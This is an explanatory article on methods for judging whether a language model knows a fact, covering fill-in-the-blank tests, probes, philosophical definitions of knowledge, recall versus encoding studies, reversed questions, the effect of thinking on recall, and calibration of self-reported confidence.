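# How to tell whether a language model knows a fact

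## What does it mean to say that a language model knows a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. That text contains a great deal of information about the world. Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) give the basic intuition behind such models, which is that a program can pick up facts while learning to guess the next word. For example, a trained model can name the capital of Austria or the author of a famous book.

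It is harder to tell whether the model knows these things. Researchers use four main methods. They question the model, observe how much it bets on an answer, count its answers over many trials, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal states. These methods often give different results for the same fact, partly because they measure different things and partly because "know" can mean several things.

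### How a model produces text

The text that a user gives to a model is the prompt. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, for which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as follows:

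h(l+1) = h(l) + MLP( h(l) + Attention( h(l) ) )

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the lists of numbers at layer l. Attention brings in information from other tokens, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result, and the layer adds what it computes to its input.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and contain whatever the model has retained from its training text. Activations, which include the hidden states, are the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt, and they change when the prompt does.

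After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Bryn Mawr College's *LLMs* (2025) describes this loop. Teaching material from Stanford University gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends where the answer should begin. The most probable next token might be "Charles", and the most probable token after that might be "Darwin". The program produces a likely continuation rather than looking up the answer. The probability that the model assigns to that continuation is called the token probability.

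Users can make the output more or less varied through a setting called temperature. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* course defines it as a number T that divides every score before the softmax:

P(w) = exp( s(w)/T ) / Σ exp( s(v)/T )

where s(w) is the score of token w and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "Charles" a model gives "Darwin" 80% and "Dickens" 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at 2 it becomes 67 to 33. As T approaches 0 the program picks "Darwin" every time, which has the same effect as greedy decoding, the rule of always taking the most probable token. High temperatures also let in rare tokens, and Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn that very flat distributions lead to incoherent text. The weights are identical in all these cases, so a figure for how often a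 model gives an answer means little without the temperature beside it.

### One fact, four tests

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model knows that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*. The obvious method is to ask it directly who wrote the book and check the answer. She may also ask for the model's stated confidence, which is a word or number for how likely the answer is to be right.

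In a betting test, a correct answer earns the model one point, a wrong answer loses it three, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's credence in its answer (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is c, then answering has an expected score of c − 3(1 − c), which is above zero only when c is greater than 0.75. So if the model answers, the tester can infer that its credence is above 0.75, provided that the payoffs govern what the model does.

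Counting means asking the model the same question many times at a fixed temperature and recording how often it gives each answer. If 90 of 100 samples name Darwin, whether as "Darwin" or "Charles Darwin", and the other ten name Alfred Russel Wallace, the answer frequency for Darwin is 0.9.

To use a probe, she needs access to the model's activations, but the model doesn't have to answer any questions. She runs many true and false statements about other subjects through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a classifier, the probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones. She then runs the sentence "Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*" through the model and reads the probability the probe assigns to it being true.

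### Three claims behind one word

A researcher who reports that the model knows who wrote the book may be making a claim about performance, that the model reliably answers correctly when the question is repeated or reworded. Asking the question once gives some evidence for this claim. Asking it many times and measuring how often the model answers correctly gives better evidence, at least for the wording and temperature she chose.

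Someone who says that a model knows a fact may instead mean that the model believes it, in the sense of having a high credence in something true. Researchers try to measure this credence with betting tests and the model's stated confidence. Many also treat token probabilities and answer frequencies as credences, although it is disputed whether models have credences at all.

The weakest claim is that the model stores the fact, meaning that it contains information from which a better prompt or a probe could recover the fact. Probes test this claim most directly, though a successful probe does not show that the model uses the same information when it answers questions. A wrong answer to a direct question does not rule out storage, because a model may encode a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked, or fail to recall it but still recognize it in a list.

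One of these claims can easily be true of a model when another is false. Suppose a model gives Darwin a probability of 55% and Wallace 45%. Under greedy decoding, it names Darwin every time someone asks the question in the same words, so its performance on the question is perfect. But if that probability counts as a credence, the model is only slightly more confident in Darwin than in Wallace, and it should decline a bet on Darwin that risks $3 to win $1.

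### Knowledge as filling in a blank

Early work used a performance test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They took most of their facts from databases that store them as triples of subject, relation and object (Dante, born-in, Florence), and used only facts whose answer is a single token. For most relations, they wrote one sentence template by hand, and they had each model rank about 21,000 words for the blank. The strongest model, BERT-large, had 340 million weights, which is small by current standards. Unlike today's chat models, it reads the text on both sides of the blank.

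On the largest collection, which has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time on average. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 22%, so a good part of BERT-large's score could come from learning which answers are common, without any knowledge of the particular subject.

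The scoring was also strict, because only the model's top-ranked word counted. BERT-large ranked the right word in its top ten about 60% of the time. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, almost the same probability, roughly 17% each, but ranked Rome first. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", it ranked "dogs" first and the expected answer, "dog", third. By the 2019 definition, the model knows neither fact. Gekhman and colleagues later defined knowledge instead by whether a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

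Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound, since another template might have drawn out more. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this view, finding that a few completed examples of the same relation in the prompt improved predictions drastically. But such scores can also overstate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues themselves cautioned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together. Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) altered the test sentences by inserting a negation or putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A later review, *Relational World Knowledge in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply under changes of this sort and that the model could guess some answers from surface cues in the wording. The scores are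 therefore a lower bound on what prompts can elicit, and some of the correct completions they count may not depend on the model knowing the fact.

Some researchers still equate knowing a fact with answering correctly. Wang and colleagues (2024) hold that a model masters a piece of knowledge if its output is one of a set of accepted answers, for instance "Biden" or "Joe Biden" for the American president in 2024.

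### What philosophers require

The traditional analysis of knowledge in philosophy requires more than a correct answer. Under this analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. The encyclopedia also describes a "lightweight" sense of "know". A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only care how many answer "Vienna". The fill-in-the-blank tests measure something close to knowledge in this lightweight sense.

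In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They start by saying that a model believes a proposition p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives. Raw probability is not enough, because most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They also asked 105 people, 50.4% of them philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists, to rate informal versions of the definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

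| Definition | Condition for a model to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (tb-knowledge) | p is true; the model believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (j-knowledge) | p is true; the model believes p; a partial explanation of the model or its inference justifies p | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
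| Knowledge as basic (g-knowledge) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (v-knowledge) | p is true; the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive accuracy (p-knowledge) | the model probably has true belief, in the sense of the first row, about p and about relevant propositions that follow from p | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

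An example from the same paper shows how much the verdict depends on the definition chosen. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was tested under greedy decoding on the fact that platypuses are mammals. It correctly answered that they are, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes the justified-belief definition because it could explain, in correct steps, why an egg-laying animal still counts as a mammal. It also passes the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. Failing the model on the true-belief definition looks harsh, because plenty of people would give the same three answers, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. That strict definition is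 useful mainly because it directs attention to related questions, which a single fill-in-the-blank item does not test.

In the survey, 54% of the philosophers said that language models do not have knowledge now, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More respondents accepted that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists objected in general to the idea that non-humans can have knowledge.

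These figures deserve some caution because the respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and personal contacts. About 38 of them were computer scientists, so each accounts for almost three percentage points in that group's results. Fierro and colleagues also left the requirement about logical consequences out of the survey's true-belief statement, and they suspect that the word "useful" put some people off the predictive definition. The survey is decent evidence that the two professions disagree about present models, but it gives little support to any one definition.

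The four methods mainly test the belief condition in these definitions, and researchers can use a reference work to check whether the proposition is true. Testing justification requires other evidence, such as tracing an answer to a training document or checking the reasoning behind it. Testing virtue would require a way to distinguish recall from guessing inside the network. Most experimental papers that use the word "knows" don't provide evidence of either justification or virtue.

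### The hesitant examinee

People can also answer correctly without confidence. The philosopher Colin Radford published the best-known case in 1966 as an objection to the belief condition, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) retell it in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*. A student named Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he gives the right year, 1603, and he gets many other dates right, though he feels that he is guessing. Radford held that Jean knew the date but did not believe it.

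Radford argues that one right date could be luck, but a long series of them indicates that Jean once learned the dates and never forgot them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two ways to resist his conclusion. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer hold that Jean tacitly believes the date, though he doesn't regard this belief as knowledge. Others deny that he knows the date, because from his own perspective he has no justification for the answer. David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a theory on, and Radford replied that "perhaps it is a clear case".

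Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gave passers-by on a university campus a modified story in which Kate has thoroughly studied the date of Elizabeth's death, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" as a guess. Thirty people were asked whether Kate knew the date, and 87% said yes. Another thirty were asked whether she believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 37% said yes. The gap may be partly due to the word "believe", because 77% of another group agreed that Kate *thought* Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some of that group took "think" to mean "guess".

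The tests would give conflicting results for Jean, much as they do for a model, however we define "know". He would give the right date if asked directly, but he would report low confidence in it and would presumably decline the bet at three to one. A conflict between methods therefore doesn't prove that one of them is faulty or that the model is concealing something.

### Calibration and validity

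Jean is badly calibrated because his confidence is too low for his record. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the share of answers it gets right at that level is c. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration describes a set of answers, so it cannot show whether a model knows one particular fact. A model can also be calibrated without knowing much. If it picks at random among four options, reports 25% confidence each time and is right a quarter of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is also different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 99% confidence on all its correct answers and 90% on all its errors separates the two perfectly, but it is grossly overconfident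 when it is wrong. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large was often correct when its probability was high, which is relevant to this ability but does not show whether the model was calibrated. Calibration has some bearing on the philosophical definitions of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal that a calibrated model's probability might serve as its justification, which would distinguish knowledge from mere belief.

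The validity of a method is whether it measures what the researcher takes it to measure. The word has two senses that matter here. In one sense, a method is valid if it agrees with other methods for measuring the same thing (psychologists call this convergent validity). Such agreement is worth little when the methods share a source. For example, if an answer is one token long, its frequency at a temperature of 1 must approach its token probability as the number of samples grows, because the program uses that probability to draw the samples. The two figures would agree even if neither were related to what the model believes.

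In the other sense, which psychologists call criterion validity, a method is valid if it agrees with a truth that the researcher has established independently. This truth has to be about the model. A researcher can easily check that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but that only shows whether the model's answer is correct. To test a method for detecting knowledge, she needs separate evidence of what the model has learned, for example from having controlled what went into its training.

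## What does a right or wrong answer to a direct question show?

A model can answer a direct question rightly or wrongly for several reasons. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that answers correctly may have learned this from its training text or guessed a band from the right city and period. If it names another band, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to produce it when asked in this way. One answer cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers ask about the same fact in several forms and compare the results.

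### Right answers without the fact

Guessing is easiest in multiple choice. With four options, a model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time. A tester can correct a set of scores for guessing but cannot tell which individual answers were lucky. Free answers are harder to guess, but the wording of a question often narrows the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues warn against test items such as "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___", because anyone who knows where Johannesburg is can fill in "South Africa" without having heard of the airline.

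A model can also work out a correct answer that it hasn't stored. Suppose it has no record of where Oasis first played, but has learned that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often appeared. It may combine these facts and answer "the Boardwalk". Someone who defines knowledge as justified true belief might accept this as knowledge, but it is a false positive for a researcher who wants to find out what the model has stored.

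Some questions have more than one documented answer, so a right answer may show only some of what a model knows or could be expected to know. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 such questions about obscure facts. The three strongest models gave no verified answer only 2.19% to 2.65% of the time, but they often left out some answers. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights gave the complete set 5.48% of the time on average, and the best model with more than a trillion weights did so 52.38% of the time. A test that accepts any one answer would miss most of these omissions.

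### Wrong answers and failures of recall

A wrong answer to an open-ended question is direct evidence only that the model failed to recall the fact, since it may still encode the fact or recognize it in a list.

People sometimes cannot produce a word they know until someone gives them its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 270 million and 72 billion weights. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

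A correct first token also gives the model information. If the question is who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and the tester supplies "Charles", the model only has to find a likely surname. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and the model had rated about equally probable. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, even when these were not among their own top candidates. This is better evidence that the models had stored something about the right answer, but they could rarely use it unaided. When the researchers had the models try out possible first characters without the answer key, accuracy improved little because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.

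A model can also give the right answer with only a low probability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct samples can make those answers reliable without teaching it new facts. This method works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer, and for some facts the right answer does not appear in 1,000 samples even though the model's internal states favor it.

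### Free answers against recognition

Whether a model appears to know something can depend on the format of the question. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model that received further training in a specialist domain. Its score for free answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, stayed level or rose slightly. The drop could mean that the training erased facts, but it could also mean that the model merely phrased its answers differently, because the TriviaQA score counts only exact matches. The multiple-choice scores don't establish that the model still recognized the facts it had stopped producing, because the three tests ask about different facts.

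In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided the first problem by inventing facts and asking about each one in both formats. They wrote 150, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether a wrong candidate does. A model that always answered yes would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

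In every model, recognition came before recall. At some stages of training, a model recognized facts well above chance but could produce almost none of them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed and recognition declined more slowly. Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, which they tested on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognize nor produce the right figure for poorly documented events. They could recognize it for better documented events, and could also produce it for the best documented ones.

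Recognition therefore detects more of what a model has stored, but it also gives more false positives. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer to the same question. After more training, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A "yes" may show only that the two names appeared together in training.

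### The WikiProfile study

Calderon and colleagues built the benchmark WikiProfile to separate encoding from recall in models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In one, the model continues the text of the Wikipedia page from the point where Paterson's name should appear. In the other, it answers a question about the bassist's name after nearly the same text. Four tasks test knowledge without the surrounding text. Two of these are direct questions whose answer is the bassist, one in the page's own wording and one in everyday language, and two are reversed questions whose answer is the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

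The researchers drew eight answers per task from each of 13 models released in 2025, at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking. Thinking means that the model generates intermediate text before its final answer, either because its developers trained it to do so or because the prompt requests it. This came to about 4.5 million answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro, itself one of the 13 models, graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160. For a task q with c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade is

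g(q) = c / (c + i)

which leaves out partly correct and ungradable answers. The model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks, always without thinking. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions. The table gives the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded, and known without thinking | Encoded, and known only with thinking | Encoded, but not known even with thinking |
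|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, the figures drop to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is now recall rather than storage.

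Results from the Gemma 3 family suggest that making a model larger helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them. Facts that a model encodes but never recalls rise from 13% of the facts tested in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But the largest model also encodes five times as many facts. As a share of the facts each model encodes, these failures fall from 91% to 41%, so recall also improves considerably with size.

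Rare facts seem to be harder to recall than to store. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth, a difference of 5 percentage points. Without thinking, it recalls 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points.

Rephrasing made little difference. None of the 104 statistical comparisons between the page's wording and everyday wording showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Older models such as BERT were more sensitive to wording in the fill-in-the-blank studies. But the new result compares only overall pass rates, which would still match if a model failed one fact in the first wording and a different fact in the second.

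### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

Passing at least one of two tasks is easier than passing four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, and the surrounding text didn't help, then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% would count as known. These figures are not far from Gemini-3-Pro's 98% and 72%, even though the hypothetical model recalls facts equally well with and without the surrounding text.

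Results on real tasks about the same fact are not independent, which reduces the effect. If a model always passed either all six tasks or none, the definitions would produce no gap. In the published results, GPT-5 without thinking passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, and all four questions for about 65%. If recall required only the direct questions, GPT-5 would fail to recall 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%. So roughly half of its measured recall failures depend on also requiring the reversed questions. The remaining 17% is still substantial, though it too comes from comparing "both" with "at least one".

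This objection applies more strongly to the result for rare facts. In another invented case, a model passes each task about a popular fact with a probability of 93% and each task about a rare fact with a probability of 77%, again independently. It would encode 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.7% of the rare ones, almost exactly as Gemini-3-Pro does, and it would know 75% and 35% of them. The definitions alone would turn a 16-point difference in pass rates into a 5-point gap in encoding and a 40-point gap in recall. The observed recall gap is only 21 points, so it is weak evidence that rare facts pose a special problem of recall. Comparing one encoding task with one direct question would be fairer.

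Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the pass mark of one half by trying five other values. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at a mark of 0.99. This addresses the concern about the pass mark, but not the one about "at least one" and "all". The comparison between answers with and without thinking is more reliable, because it applies the same rule to the same four questions.

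The encoding tasks may also fail to measure storage because they show the model about 100 words of the source page, and a model with broad knowledge might infer the missing name from them. To reduce this risk, the researchers excluded thinking from these tasks so that the model could not reason its way to an answer in writing. They also had a model screen the candidate items and discard any that a reader could guess from common knowledge, such as a sentence that gave the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and left a blank for "Iran". This left 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. The researchers took 5,000 of these, balanced by topic and type of answer, and later filters cut that number to about 2,200.

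The surrounding text probably still hints at some answers. The screening instructions include, as an example of a suitable item, a passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A model that knows where those games took place could fill in the blank without knowing anything about the stadium. The researchers also inspected 237 facts by hand and removed 43, but this check would tend to miss items that are too easy, because they chose facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question. Gemma3-1B's low score, 14%, shows that the surrounding text doesn't give most answers away to a small model, but it is weaker evidence of what a much larger model could infer. A tester could measure how much a model infers from the text by running the same tasks on events that took place after its training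 ended.

The 95–98% is therefore best read as the share of facts a model can complete when given the page's context. Some of those completions may be inferences, and the figure for recall depends heavily on how many questions a model has to pass.

### Reversed questions

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot do this. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description in one set of facts and after it in another.

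When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, its accuracy was at most 0.1%, and the correct name was not even more probable than a random one from the same set. The models had the logic needed to reverse a fact, since they did so easily when the fact was in the prompt.

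Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This result is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text had each order, and GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

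The effect is much milder in WikiProfile, where the training text may contain many of the facts in both orders. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and the reversed questions for 74%. When the models had to answer freely, all except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on the reversed questions. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The pattern held when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

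Calderon and colleagues argue from this that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them. However, a model could also pass the reversed question without having stored any link from the bassist to the band. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall the fact in its original order, from the band to its bassist, and check whether the bassist matches. It may also be able to rule out wrong options. In the study's example, one of these is Friends Again, which the question already mentions as the members' former group.

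Training experiments are also evidence against the idea that a model stores a fact once and can recall it in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce reversal failures and found that a model learned the reversed order only if training had made it predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The model's internal states looked more like two separate entries than one shared entry. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly identical in the two directions, and attributes the failures to left-to-right prediction rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

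A model that answers a reversed question wrongly may still know the fact, and one that answers it correctly in multiple choice may not have stored the reversed link. A tester who cares about what a model can do for its users should ask in both directions and report the scores separately.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

In WikiProfile, thinking let GPT-5 recall another 19% of its encoded facts in reversed questions and another 12% in direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It is less obvious why intermediate text helps a model remember a name than why it helps with arithmetic, since remembering a name has no steps to work through.

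Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. They took 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions and measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Thinking raised this figure for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

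Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation, because each additional token gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

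The content of the thinking accounts for much of the rest. With thinking switched off, Gemini-2.5-Flash gives a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it lists the kings in order and arrives at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed every statement that gave the answer, and supplied the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. The model then answered correctly, while filler of similar length did not help. Across both sets of questions, the lists of facts also worked considerably better than filler. The researchers compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

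Thinking could also make a model more likely to succeed in at least one of 100 samples simply by making its guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation on WikiProfile. If thinking only added variety, a model would give the right answer by chance more often but would not become more consistent. Models trained to think did become more consistent. The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more weights, which thought only because they were prompted to, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time, so more variety is the likelier explanation for their results.

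In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not know without thinking, and less than 20% of those it did not encode. This fits the view that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. But inference could also explain the difference, because a model that has not stored a fact is less likely to have stored the related facts it would need to infer it.

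Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer, since it may invent the facts it reasons from. Gekhman and colleagues checked these intermediate facts with a model that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably cause both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question and found a smaller difference in the same direction. Some of those comparisons use as few as ten samples per group, so noise could account for part of the difference.

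## Can a model report whether it knows?

A tester can also ask a model about its own knowledge, such as how likely its answer about *On the Origin of Species* is to be right, or whether it could answer the question at all. These reports are easy to collect because they require only a prompt. They are useful if they separate what the model knows from what it doesn't, but even a useful report may not come from the model inspecting its own state.

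### Three kinds of report

The simplest way for a model to report whether it knows a fact is to state its confidence. The tester asks the model to give a number between 0 and 1 with its answer, as in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), or to add a verbal hedge such as "uncertain". The model generates this report like any other text, so a stated confidence of 0.9 may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

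Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described another method, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first proposes an answer, say "Charles Darwin". A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct, "True" or "False". The tester ignores the reply itself and looks up how probable each reply was. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives a careful version of the calculation. A vocabulary usually contains several forms of each word, such as "True", "TRUE" and a form with a space in front, so the tester adds up the probabilities of all the forms and computes

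P(True) = T / (T + F)

where T is the total for "True" and F the total for "False". If T is 0.6 and F is 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(True) is 0.75.

In the third method, before the model proposes any answer, it predicts whether it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The training data are questions the model has already tried, each labeled with whether it was right. The tester then applies the predictor to new questions.

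Anthropic's 2022 paper *Language models (mostly) know what they know* found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and that P(True) did well on a range of tasks. Self-evaluation improved when a model first saw many of its own sampled answers. P(IK) carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where it was poorly calibrated. It also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text, so it measures the chance of a right answer given everything in the prompt, not only what the weights store.

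### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × | accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b) |

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of all answers. A perfect score is 0. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has a separate measure called the AUROC. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

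A model that guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar case to argue for reporting both measures. A high ECE is easier to correct than a low AUROC. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. A fitted correction that replaced each stated confidence level with the model's accuracy at that level reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence cannot improve the AUROC, which was only 0.53 to 0.60. A calibrated score from token probabilities reached 0.63 to 0.75 for the same models.

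Models' confidence reports discriminate weakly partly because they use very few numbers. When Shrivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it reported exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, and a score can't distinguish between answers that share it. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer models. In work by Dai on leading models, including GPT-5.2, three values accounted for over 75% of reports on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative reports.

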